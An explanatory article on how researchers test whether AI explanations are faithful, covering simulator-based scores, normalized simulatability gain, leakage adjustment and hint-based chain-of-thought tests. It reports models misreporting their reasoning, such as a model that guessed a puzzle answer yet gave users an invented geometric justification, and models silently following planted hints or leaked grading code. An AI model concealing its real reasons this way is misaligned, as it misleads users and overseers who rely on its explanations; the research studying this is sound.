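# Measuring whether AI explanations are faithful: simulators and direct prediction

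## What is a faithful explanation, and why test it by prediction?

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour is an account of why the model gave a particular answer, or why it tends to give answers of a certain kind. Most current models are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data and store it in millions or billions of numbers. Existing methods can recover only fragments of the reasons for a decision from those numbers. Engineers looking for a fault therefore rely on explanations, as do loan applicants who want to know why a bank's model rejected them. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually causes the answers of the target model, the model it is supposed to explain.

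Researchers test four main kinds of explanation:

- A self-explanation is the target model's own account of its answer, such as "I rejected this application because the repayment is too large for the income."
- A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers: "Income is 2,800 and the repayment is 1,000, so the ratio is 2.8, which is too low." It serves as a self-explanation whenever a reader takes it for the reason behind the answer.
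- A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance, often as a heat map over the words: income 0.7, repayment 0.3, postcode 0.
- A concept explanation puts a readable label on something inside the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes its tests of that model, labels one internal feature "Fictional content and entities".

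### Faithful, plausible and correct

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that language-processing researchers often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, if a developer trains a second program on human-written reasons to explain a model's decisions, its explanations will sound human, but nothing in the training makes them reflect what the first model computed.

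The two authors illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it and relies on it in a legal decision.

A milder case appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. During training, the model received a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube. Its private reasoning amounted to a guess that the answer to such puzzles is commonly B. But its reply to the user gave a short geometrical argument, about diagonals meeting at shared edges, that appears nowhere in that reasoning. A user who saw only the reply could not have known that the model had guessed.

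An explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong. If a loan model approves people who later default, a faithful explanation describes the bad criterion it used, which is what someone trying to repair the model needs to know. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using gold labels (the answers that human annotators marked as correct) to test faithfulness. These labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should do, so the test drifts towards measuring plausibility.

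An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In one invented example, a system's heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions, even though every map misrepresents what the model relied on.

### Why nobody can check faithfulness directly

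An explanation cannot be tested by comparing it with the true account of the model's reasoning, because no such account exists. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot supply one, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have needed it. For the same reason, nobody can assemble a set of explanations already known to be faithful to check new ones against. Even careful human ratings measure only how plausible an explanation is.

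Building a model whose workings seem open to view doesn't solve the problem either. Many researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation of its output, but later studies cast doubt on that reading. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other. In the cube puzzle, the model's private reasoning showed that its reply was invented, but that reasoning is also text the model produced, and it may not be faithful either.

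They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter and simpler than the process it describes, so it must be wrong for some inputs, and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. It would be more useful to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, an explanation of a loan model might be accurate for salaried applicants but not for self-employed ones.

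### Prediction as a test

An explanation of what drives a model's answers should imply what happens when the input changes, and a tester can check this by changing the input and observing the model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues give two examples. In the first, a model screens job applicants, and its explanation for a decision includes the claim that it does not consider gender or race. It should then reach the same decision when the tester switches the applicant's gender. In the second, a medical model predicts that a patient has no heart disease and cites the patient's age, so a reader might reasonably infer that a different age would change the prediction. The altered applicant and patient are counterfactual inputs, which are changed versions of an input used to test whether the target model's answer changes as the explanation implies.

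These tests concern what Mayne and colleagues call explanatory faithfulness, which is whether an explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning. The tests don't cover causal faithfulness, which is whether writing the explanation helped produce the answer. An explanation that the model writes after answering can describe its reasoning accurately, even though writing it didn't affect the answer.

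Feature attributions allow the same kind of check. If a heat map marks three words as decisive, erasing them should change the answer, and erasing the words it marks as irrelevant should not.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways to get predictions from an explanation. Some explanations, such as decision trees and lists of rules, can make decisions by themselves. The tester runs the explanation and the model on the same inputs and measures how often they agree, which is called fidelity. Most explanations are ordinary prose and cannot be run. For these, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a task in 2017 that they named forward simulation, in which a person reads the explanation and the input and then predicts the model's output. The reader is called the simulator, and in recent work it is often another language model.

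A simulator and direct prediction can give different answers from the same explanation. Suppose a loan model's self-explanation is "I approve when income is at least three times the repayment." A new applicant has an income of 2.8 times the repayment and has held the same job for eleven years. A simulator reads the rule and the application. The ratio falls just short, but lenders usually value a steady job, so the simulator guesses "approve". In direct prediction, the explanation itself determines the predicted answer, without anyone's judgement. Since 2.8 is less than 3, the prediction is "reject". In both tests, the tester then runs the loan model on the application to check the prediction.

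If the model rejects the applicant, the rule was right about this case, but the simulator's wrong guess counts against the explanation. If the model approves, the rule was wrong or incomplete, but a careless tester would credit the explanation for the simulator's correct guess, which came from general knowledge about lending. The simulator's score therefore depends on both the quality of the explanation and the habits of its reader. Direct prediction doesn't depend on a reader, but it works here only because the explanation states a threshold. A tester couldn't use "I look at the applicant's overall financial health" to predict the model's decision at a ratio of 2.8 or any other.

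Forward simulation is also hard to reconcile with the advice to keep human judgement out of the evaluation. The simulator does not rate the explanation, which is an improvement on asking people whether they find it convincing. But a person who finds an explanation convincing may rely on it more when guessing, so plausibility can still affect the result.

What people predict also matters. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) asked 50 people to judge whether a system had correctly answered multi-step questions. Half the answers were correct. Participants were right 58% of the time when they saw only the question and answer, and 63.5% of the time when they also saw simpler sub-questions and the system's answers to them. This extra information helped people judge when to trust the system, but the result is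 weaker evidence about faithfulness, because whether an answer is correct depends on the gold label as well as on the model.

A failed prediction is stronger evidence against an explanation than a successful one is for it. If a model rejects an applicant with a ratio of 2.8, the rejection fits a threshold of three, but it fits a threshold of 2.9 equally well, and it also fits a model that ignores income and rejects everyone from the applicant's postcode. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about language models that offer reasons for human choices. A system that predicts choices well and explains them persuasively could pass many evaluations without identifying what caused any of them. Testers can rule out some explanations by choosing inputs on which they predict different decisions, such as ratios of 2.95 and 3.05, or the same applicant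 at addresses in two postcodes. It is also disputed whether behaviour alone can ever settle what happens inside a model.

### The decline of hint-based tests

For several years, the best-known test of self-explanations relied on planted hints. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A. If the model switches to A, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. This partly makes up for the lack of a true account of the model's reasoning, because the tester planted one cause and so knows what it is. In a 2025 study, Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, while DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

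Later that year Anthropic gave up on the method, writing in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, "We do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." The older evaluations relied on subtle misbehaviour that recent models no longer regularly showed. Anthropic found no clearly misleading cases in the transcripts it reviewed, so it still expected the model's reasoning to be faithful enough to be useful for safety. Faithfulness matters because developers read chains of thought to catch dangerous plans, and that works only if the text reflects what the model is going to do.

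Later cards report other checks in place of a dedicated test:

- In Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the company wrote that it had no trusted metrics for reasoning faithfulness, and that it did not believe safety currently depended on them.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a search for hidden codes. Researchers trained one copy of the base model on original reasoning texts and another on paraphrases. The two did about equally well at mathematics, so the useful content was very likely in the readable meaning. That leaves open whether the meaning names the real causes of an answer.
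- For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged the model's stated reasoning a good reflection of its subsequent behaviour.
- For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic had a judge model score "unfaithful thinking" across roughly 3,200 simulated sessions and found significantly less of it than in Opus 4.8. The score covers reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only the final reply. It would catch the cube puzzle, but it would miss a cause that appears in neither text.
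- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has a section on how well the model can control its chain of thought and none devoted to reasoning faithfulness.

The premise behind the retreat is partly mistaken. The post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* repeats the hint test on thirty models, including ten Claude models, using an automated research system from the safety organisation Redwood Research. All thirty still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Sonnet 4.5 almost never follows a user's mistaken suggestion, but it follows a wrong visual marker on 24% of the questions that count, and leaked grading code influences it much more. The newest GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints at some of the highest rates and rarely mention them. The post credits Fabien Roger of Anthropic with spotting the error in the system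 cards.

So the signal has weakened but not vanished. Another problem with the test is that someone must decide whether a chain of thought really relies on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses three judge models, instructed to answer "no" if the text mentions the hint only to dismiss it or to check it independently. It also cuts each chain of thought to 4,000 characters before judging, so any mention in the part removed isn't counted. In the thirty-model post, Claude 3 Opus judged DeepSeek R1 considerably less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did on the same transcripts, and there was no way to tell which judge was right. The hint test therefore has a version of the reader problem in the loan example.

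Mayne and colleagues treated the hint test's failure as settled, called it the "vanishing signal problem", and proposed prediction as the replacement. The repeat experiments weaken part of that case. The better argument for prediction is that it can test more influences. The tester can vary income, age, gender or anything else in an ordinary input, including factors that the explanation leaves out, and gets data even when the model behaves well. A hint test examines only one influence, which the tester planted, and yields data only when the hint changes the model's answer.

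## How does a simulator turn an explanation into a score?

To score an explanation with a simulator, a tester needs the target model's answers to two related inputs and the simulator's guess at the second answer. The procedure runs like this:

1. The tester gives the target model an input, such as the question "Can eagles fly?"
2. The target model answers "yes" and gives the explanation "all birds can fly".
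3. The tester chooses a counterfactual input, "Can penguins fly?"
4. The simulator reads the first question, its answer, the explanation and the new question, then guesses how the target model will answer the new one. Penguins are birds, so the explanation points to "yes".
5. The tester puts the penguin question to the target model by itself.
6. The guess counts as correct if it matches the target model's answer.

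The last step compares the guess with the target model's answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. If the model answers that penguins can fly, the guess was correct, and the explanation gets credit for revealing a mistaken rule. If the model answers "no", the explanation was misleading, even though "no" is the right answer.

The example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). This kind of test is older than the paper, which first appeared in 2023 and brought it to the free-text explanations of language models.

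### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed a second task alongside forward simulation, called counterfactual simulation. A person sees the input, the explanation and the model's output, and has to name a change to the input that would change the output. For the loan applicant whose income is 2.8 times the repayment, the forward task is to predict the rejection, and the counterfactual task is to work out that a higher income would lead to approval.

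Forward simulation becomes trivial if the explanation gives away the output. LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour around one input, displays the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They also changed the counterfactual task by having participants predict the model's output on an input that the researchers had already edited, which is easier to run on a large scale than asking people to invent edits. The eagle and penguin test has this form.

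### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues score an explanation on two measures. One is precision, the share of simulatable counterfactual inputs on which the simulator's guess matches the target model's answer. An input is simulatable if the explanation implies an answer to it. Suppose the explanation is "all birds can fly" and the tester asks whether penguins, ostriches, sparrows, gulls and bats can fly. The bat question isn't counted, because bats aren't birds. The simulator guesses "yes" for the four birds. If the target model answers "no" for penguins and "yes" for the other three, precision is 3/4.

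Generality measures how varied the simulatable inputs are. It equals one minus the average similarity between pairs of them, judged for example by the words they share. "All birds can fly" applies to a wider range of questions than "eagles can fly", so it should score higher. If precision were the only measure, an explanation could score perfectly by implying almost nothing. Precision and generality were almost uncorrelated in the experiments.

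Deciding what an explanation implies takes judgement. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought they could infer from this how the model would approach "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it could again compare lifespans, while others thought the explanation implied nothing about turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore instructed simulators to decide whether the explanation logically entails an answer, using ordinary human knowledge to fill any gaps.

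That rule can penalize an explanation for the target model's factual errors. From "omnivores can use chopsticks", a simulator should infer that the model will answer "yes" for pigs. If the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation, but the explanation would still lose the point. This is a simulator confound, an influence on the score that comes from the simulator rather than the explanation or the target model. The researchers accepted it because probing the model's knowledge for every question would take too long.

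The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. The first used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, with human annotators as simulators. In the second, the target model picked which of two replies people had preferred, and GPT-4 acted as the simulator. Language models wrote counterfactual inputs to fit each explanation, ten per explanation for StrategyQA and six for the preference task. Even so, only about 59% of the StrategyQA inputs were simulatable.

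In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. Across StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, where chance is 50%. People who explained their own answers reached 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions. Precision barely correlated with people's ratings of plausibility (0.012).

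Chen and colleagues checked whether the measure could tell good explanations from bad ones. They took StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly and forced it to defend the answer it had not chosen. Normal explanations scored 83.4 on precision, and the forced ones scored 38.2. The measure can therefore detect a gross mismatch between explanation and behaviour, but the check is lenient. Since the model's own answers were all correct, every forced explanation argued for something false, and a score that only measured whether statements were true might have shown a similar gap. The check also doesn't show whether precision can distinguish between two explanations that both support the model's real answer, which is the comparison testers usually need.

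### Scoring explanations of longer texts

A guess at a yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong, but nobody can guess the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore use a language model to split each explanation into small units of information, such as "the key event" or "quotes". A new article is simulatable if it contains every unit. Precision is the share of those units that appear in the target model's summary of the article.

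When human annotators scored GPT-4 Turbo this way, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The procedure caused some of the trouble with medicine, because the language model split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news. The researchers still attributed the low medical scores to the target model's behaviour. When they gave the model the explanation to follow while generating the outputs, precision rose to 1.00.

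The high scores for news are harder to interpret. Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so a reader could predict that without an explanation.

### Why later studies subtract a baseline

Precision reflects both what the simulator learned from the explanation and what it would have guessed without it. In Chen and colleagues' results, average precision was 89.0 on the preference task and 79.8 on StrategyQA, although the target models did worse on the preference task. The preference task's explanations may have been better, or the models' preferences may have been easier to guess. The two tasks also used different simulators.

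To separate these influences, the simulator can guess twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The increase in accuracy is the simulatability gain. Hase and Bansal measured it in 2020 with 32 trained undergraduates, who gave more than 2,100 responses about five explanation methods. Before seeing any explanations, the students predicted the model correctly 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% of the time on income data. LIME explanations raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data. None of the five methods made a clear difference on the film reviews.

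Testing the simulator without explanations can change the conclusion about a whole set of explanation methods. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) showed GPT-4 ten of a small model's answers and had it predict the probability that the model would answer "yes" to new questions. For one of the two target models, always predicting the average gave an error of 0.15, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual ones). GPT-4's error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with each of four kinds of explanation. Without the no-explanation test, the improvement over 0.15 would have seemed to come from the explanations, when almost all of it came from GPT-4's ability to generalise from examples.

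*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) added the baseline phase that Chen and colleagues' design lacked, then used the two phases to compare kinds of explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5 mini predict how three open models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Reasoning that the target model wrote before answering raised the rate of exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations it wrote after answering added only 3 to 4. Pointing out the most influential sentence in the passage added 10 to 17 points, but pointing out single words added almost nothing. Chen and colleagues had found the two kinds of self-explanation about equally precise. The baseline may not fully account for the disagreement, because the tasks and models also differed.

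### Normalized simulatability gain

The plain gain favours cases that are hard to guess. A simulator that is right 95% of the time without an explanation can gain at most five points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

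Suppose a simulator's accuracy is 0.70 without the explanations and 0.79 with them. The gain is 0.09, the largest possible gain is 0.30, and NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. In a hundred cases, the number of wrong guesses fell from 30 to 21. That drop of 9 is a net figure. For example, the explanations might have corrected 14 wrong guesses and spoiled 5 right ones. An NSG of 1 means that every guess was right with the explanations, and a negative NSG means that the explanations made the simulator less accurate.

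An improvement from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives an NSG of 0.30, but that score reflects a net change of three guesses in a hundred, so chance affects it more. Mayne and colleagues warn that the measure becomes noisy when the baseline is high.

### The test on 18 models

Mayne and colleagues applied the formula to 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets, and each had two possible answers. In six datasets, the model is given a few features of a person and answers a question such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. In the seventh, Moral Machines, it chooses which of two groups a self-driving car should hit when its brakes fail. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all, each consisting of a question and a counterfactual input.

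For the six datasets about people, each counterfactual input is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. Using existing records avoids describing people who couldn't exist. When the researchers tried an earlier method that edits one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. The two-feature limit keeps the new case similar enough for the explanation to be relevant. In a follow-up with Qwen3-32B, NSG fell steadily as the researchers allowed more features to differ. The Moral Machines pairs instead have the same kinds of character in both scenarios but in different numbers.

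Five language models served as simulators, and the researchers averaged their results. Each simulator made its first guess from the original case, the target model's answer to it and the new case, and its second guess from the same information plus the explanation. NSG therefore measures what the explanation adds when the simulator already has the target model's original answer.

This choice of baseline affects how models rank. In a check on the Qwen 3 models, the researchers hid the original case and its answer from the simulator when it made its first guess. The gains stayed positive, but the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, went from the lowest score in its family to the highest. It gives nearly the same answer to every case, so seeing just one answer greatly improves a simulator's predictions of the others.

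With the standard baseline, all 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table gives the results for six of them, in percent. Its last column shows how often all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Target model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
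| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Simulators given explanations predicted Claude Opus 4.5 almost as well as they predicted GPT-5.2. Claude's NSG is lower partly because its answers were easier to guess without explanations, so a low NSG does not mean a model is hard to predict. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

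NSG also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on Moral Machines. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on Moral Machines, which means simulators predicted its choices less accurately with its explanations than without them.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five simulators guess wrongly after reading it. Among the ten models with reported figures, the share of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

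The label fits that explanation, but the definition is broader than the name suggests, because it also includes cases that the simulators would have got wrong without the explanation.

### How high could the score go?

No simulator can reach an NSG of 100% if the target model's answers to the same question vary. To find the highest possible NSG, or ceiling, the researchers ran two models repeatedly on every counterfactual input and calculated the score of a simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this ideal simulator would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%. That ceiling corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%, while the real simulators achieved 81%. Gemma 3 27B had an NSG ceiling of 91.0% and a measured NSG of 34.9%.

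Mayne and colleagues conclude that inconsistency accounts for only a minority of the measured unfaithfulness. Some of the rest comes from simulator errors, since a simulator that misreads a faithful explanation lowers the score just as an unfaithful explanation does. The ceiling calculation doesn't separate these two causes.

The measure also penalises some faithful explanations. In another Moral Machines case, GPT-5.2 explained that both outcomes were equivalent and that it was choosing arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it gave a simulator no basis for a prediction. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG does not account for explanations that express uncertainty.

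### What the researchers conclude

Mayne and colleagues argue that self-explanations are imperfect but contain information about how a model decides, and that developers should keep using them alongside other methods. They also report that a model's own explanations helped simulators slightly more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer.

The paper lists several limits. The result depends on which counterfactual inputs the tester chooses, and the main experiment used only short descriptions built from tables. On a set of written questions about social stereotypes, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, far below the same models' main scores. Extending the measure to free-form text remains an open problem. The simulators were not the strongest models available, and stronger ones might get more information from the explanations or need them less. Occasionally,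 a target model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

Two of the limits matter most for safety. NSG is an average, so a model can score well despite a serious failure in a rare case. The models in this experiment also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results don't show how faithful a model's explanations would be if it were trying to hide its reasoning.

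## Can a simulator score well without learning anything from the explanation?

A simulator can match the target model's answers without learning how the model reached them. It may solve the original task itself, copy an answer the explanation gives away, or rely on facts the explanation never mentions. It may also guess better after reading almost any sensible text about the case. Subtracting a no-explanation baseline, as normalized simulatability gain (NSG) does, corrects for only some of these effects.

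### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

Suppose a target model predicts people's occupations from short biographies. A simulator can infer from the same biography that a person is a surgeon. If the target model is usually right, the simulator will usually match it, whatever the explanation contains.

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, built a test to guard against this. It scores concept explanations of text classifiers, which are models that sort texts into classes. The researchers pick out directions in a classifier's internal activity, label each one with the words that activate it most strongly, and calculate how far it pushes the classifier towards or away from each class. A language model then acts as the simulator, in three phases:

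1. It reads a description of the task and the class names. In some versions it also sees the most important concepts for each class.
2. It reads 20 texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts behind each answer.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers to 20 new texts, which come without explanations.

The classifier got 20 of the 40 texts right and 20 wrong, so a simulator that always gives the correct label should match it only about half the time. Even so, when GPT-4o mini acted as the simulator and saw the real class names, explanations made no clear difference to its score. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts.

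A year later, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* on six datasets, using four small open models as simulators. They tested feature attributions and written reasons as well as concept explanations. In their simplest baseline, the simulator saw only the task description, the class names and the text to classify, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's answers. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

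That is surprising because the classifier got only half the texts right. In a set of 100 texts, a score of 0.7 means 70 matches. At most 50 of these can come from texts the classifier got right, so the simulator must have reproduced at least 20 of its 50 errors without ever seeing its answers. Perhaps some texts mislead both models in the same way. For example, both might answer "physician" for a surgeon whose biography mostly describes general practice. A tester who expected 0.5 from pure task-solving could have mistaken 0.7 for knowledge of the classifier.

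On film reviews from IMDB, the four simulators did score about 0.5, matching the classifier 45% to 53% of the time with every kind of prompt. In the simplest baseline, all four matched the correct label more than 90% of the time. Most prompts included examples of the classifier getting reviews wrong, but the simulators still labelled the reviews correctly.

Explanations changed little on the other datasets too. For three of the simulators (Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B and Phi-4), average scores stayed around 0.64 to 0.68 whatever the prompt contained. Concept explanations generally added one to three percentage points over the matching baseline. Feature attributions significantly improved scores only for Qwen, and written reasons did not significantly improve them for any of the three. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, did best with examples and no explanations, and every type of explanation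 lowered its score. This may be because it was the weakest of the four.

The quality of the concepts hardly seemed to affect the score. In a test with three occupations (dentist, physician and surgeon), one method described its main concept for "dentist" as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified". Another produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counted against "dentist". A reader would learn far more from the dental terms, but both methods scored 0.712 on average.

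Poché and colleagues caution that these results don't prove the simulators made no use of the explanations. The explanations may have contained little information that the simulators didn't already have. The clearest gains came on GoEmotions, where baseline scores were lower and the simulator has to separate similar classes such as anger and annoyance. This fits the idea that easy tasks hide whatever an explanation contributes. The simulators also had no more than about 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. People might also do better, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* runs the comparison with both people and language models.

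Task-solving can therefore make an explanation look better or worse than it is. A raw score of 0.7 can make an explanation that contributed nothing look useful, and subtracting the baseline corrects that. But if the simulator solves the task instead of reading the explanation, even a faithful explanation will show almost no gain, and subtracting the baseline can't reveal that it was faithful.

Poché and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers even when it disagreed with them, but scores generally fell. They recommend choosing new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge, including many examples the target model gets wrong, and reporting results separately for several simulators.

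### Explanations that give away the answer

If a loan model's explanation ends with "so I rejected the application", a simulator that has to predict the decision can copy it from the explanation. This problem, called label leakage, was a particular danger in early studies of written explanations, which asked the simulator to predict the same answer that was being explained.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a commonsense question that asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The model's explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." A simulator can pick the right option from that sentence without seeing the question.

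Good explanations also leak. The researchers estimated that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time on the commonsense questions and about 97% of the time on SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Discarding every leaking explanation would leave few to test.

They therefore measure the effect of leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. The effect is the simulatability gain on a single item: +1 if the explanation corrects a wrong guess, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 otherwise. The simulator also makes a guess from the explanation alone. If that guess is right, the explanation counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, is the average of the two groups' mean effects:

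LAS = ½ × (mean effect of leaking explanations + mean effect of non-leaking explanations)

Here is an invented example with 100 explanations:

| Group | Explanations | Right without | Right with | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 80 | +0.30 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 8 | −0.20 |

Overall, the simulator improves from 68 correct guesses to 88, an accuracy gain of 0.20. LAS is only (0.30 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.05, because the explanations that did not give away the answer lowered the simulator's accuracy.

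The adjustment changed the results considerably. On the commonsense questions, one model's explanations let the simulator predict 92.3% of its answers, slightly more than the 90.1% for people's explanations of their own answers. But the model's LAS was −1.3 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero, while the human explanations scored 14.7. On SNLI, another model's explanations gave 93.7% accuracy but an LAS of −15.8, and its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator.

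Leakage also affected how people rated the explanations. The best predictor of a high quality rating from crowd workers was whether the simulator could work out the answer from the explanation alone, so an explanation can seem more plausible by restating its conclusion.

LAS limits the influence of leakage but doesn't remove it. In the invented example, the leaking group still contributes +0.30, and some or all of that may come from simulators copying the answer. The non-leaking group also counts for half the score however small it is, so if 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the result and make it noisy. The division into groups also depends on the simulator, which in this study was T5-Base, a small language model. When three of the researchers did the same task by hand on 600 items, they found 87 leaking explanations that T5-Base had classed as non-leaking.

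Counterfactual inputs are another remedy for leakage, which is one reason Chen and colleagues use them. The explanation "all birds can fly" may give away the answer about eagles, but a simulator still has to apply it to penguins. The standard baseline of Mayne and colleagues also helps because it already includes the target model's original answer, so an explanation that only repeats that answer adds nothing.

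### Why hiding the class names failed

*ConSim* hid the class names to try to stop simulators from solving the task. Each occupation was given a label, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". A simulator could still recognise a surgeon's biography, but it had to use the examples and explanations to work out which label to give it.

This appeared to work. GPT-4o mini's scores now rose clearly when it received explanations, and the test separated good methods from bad ones. Across all the experiments, a method that breaks the classifier's activity into non-negative parts ranked first. Two older methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation.

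Poché and colleagues then tested a deliberately empty explanation, in which the only concept for each class is the name of the class. When the simulator can see the class names, this explains "surgeon" with "surgeon", and the simulator's average score was within 0.002 of the no-explanation baseline. When the names are hidden, the same explanation links Class_0 to "surgeon" and so reveals what the label means. The simulator can then recognize a surgeon's biography on its own and answer "Class_0".

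When the names were hidden, this empty explanation scored on average 0.022 higher than the best real concept method and 0.138 higher than the baseline without explanations. Yet it contains no information about how the classifier makes decisions. The same list would suit any classifier that predicts the same occupations, however it chooses between them. Hiding the names was supposed to prevent task-solving, but the explanations made it possible again.

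This casts doubt on the rankings of the real methods too. The words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identify a hidden class almost as well as the word "dentist" does. A method could rank highly because its concepts reveal the classes, even if the classifier relies on something else. Deleting class names from the explanations wouldn't prevent this, since synonyms and related words would still reveal the classes.

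Poché and colleagues recommend that any test that hides the class names also include an empty explanation that only lists them. A method that scores lower than this list may still be faithful, but its score is not evidence of that.

### Facts the explanation never mentions

Even a simulator that reads the explanation carefully may need other facts to apply it. Chen and colleagues give an example in their instructions to the language models that wrote their counterfactual questions. The original question is whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. The answer is "no", because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it, which also requires knowing the bill's weight.

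The explanation gives the weight of the pea and suggests comparing weights, but it doesn't give the weight of a dollar bill. A simulator with prior knowledge that a bill weighs about 1 gram will predict "yes".

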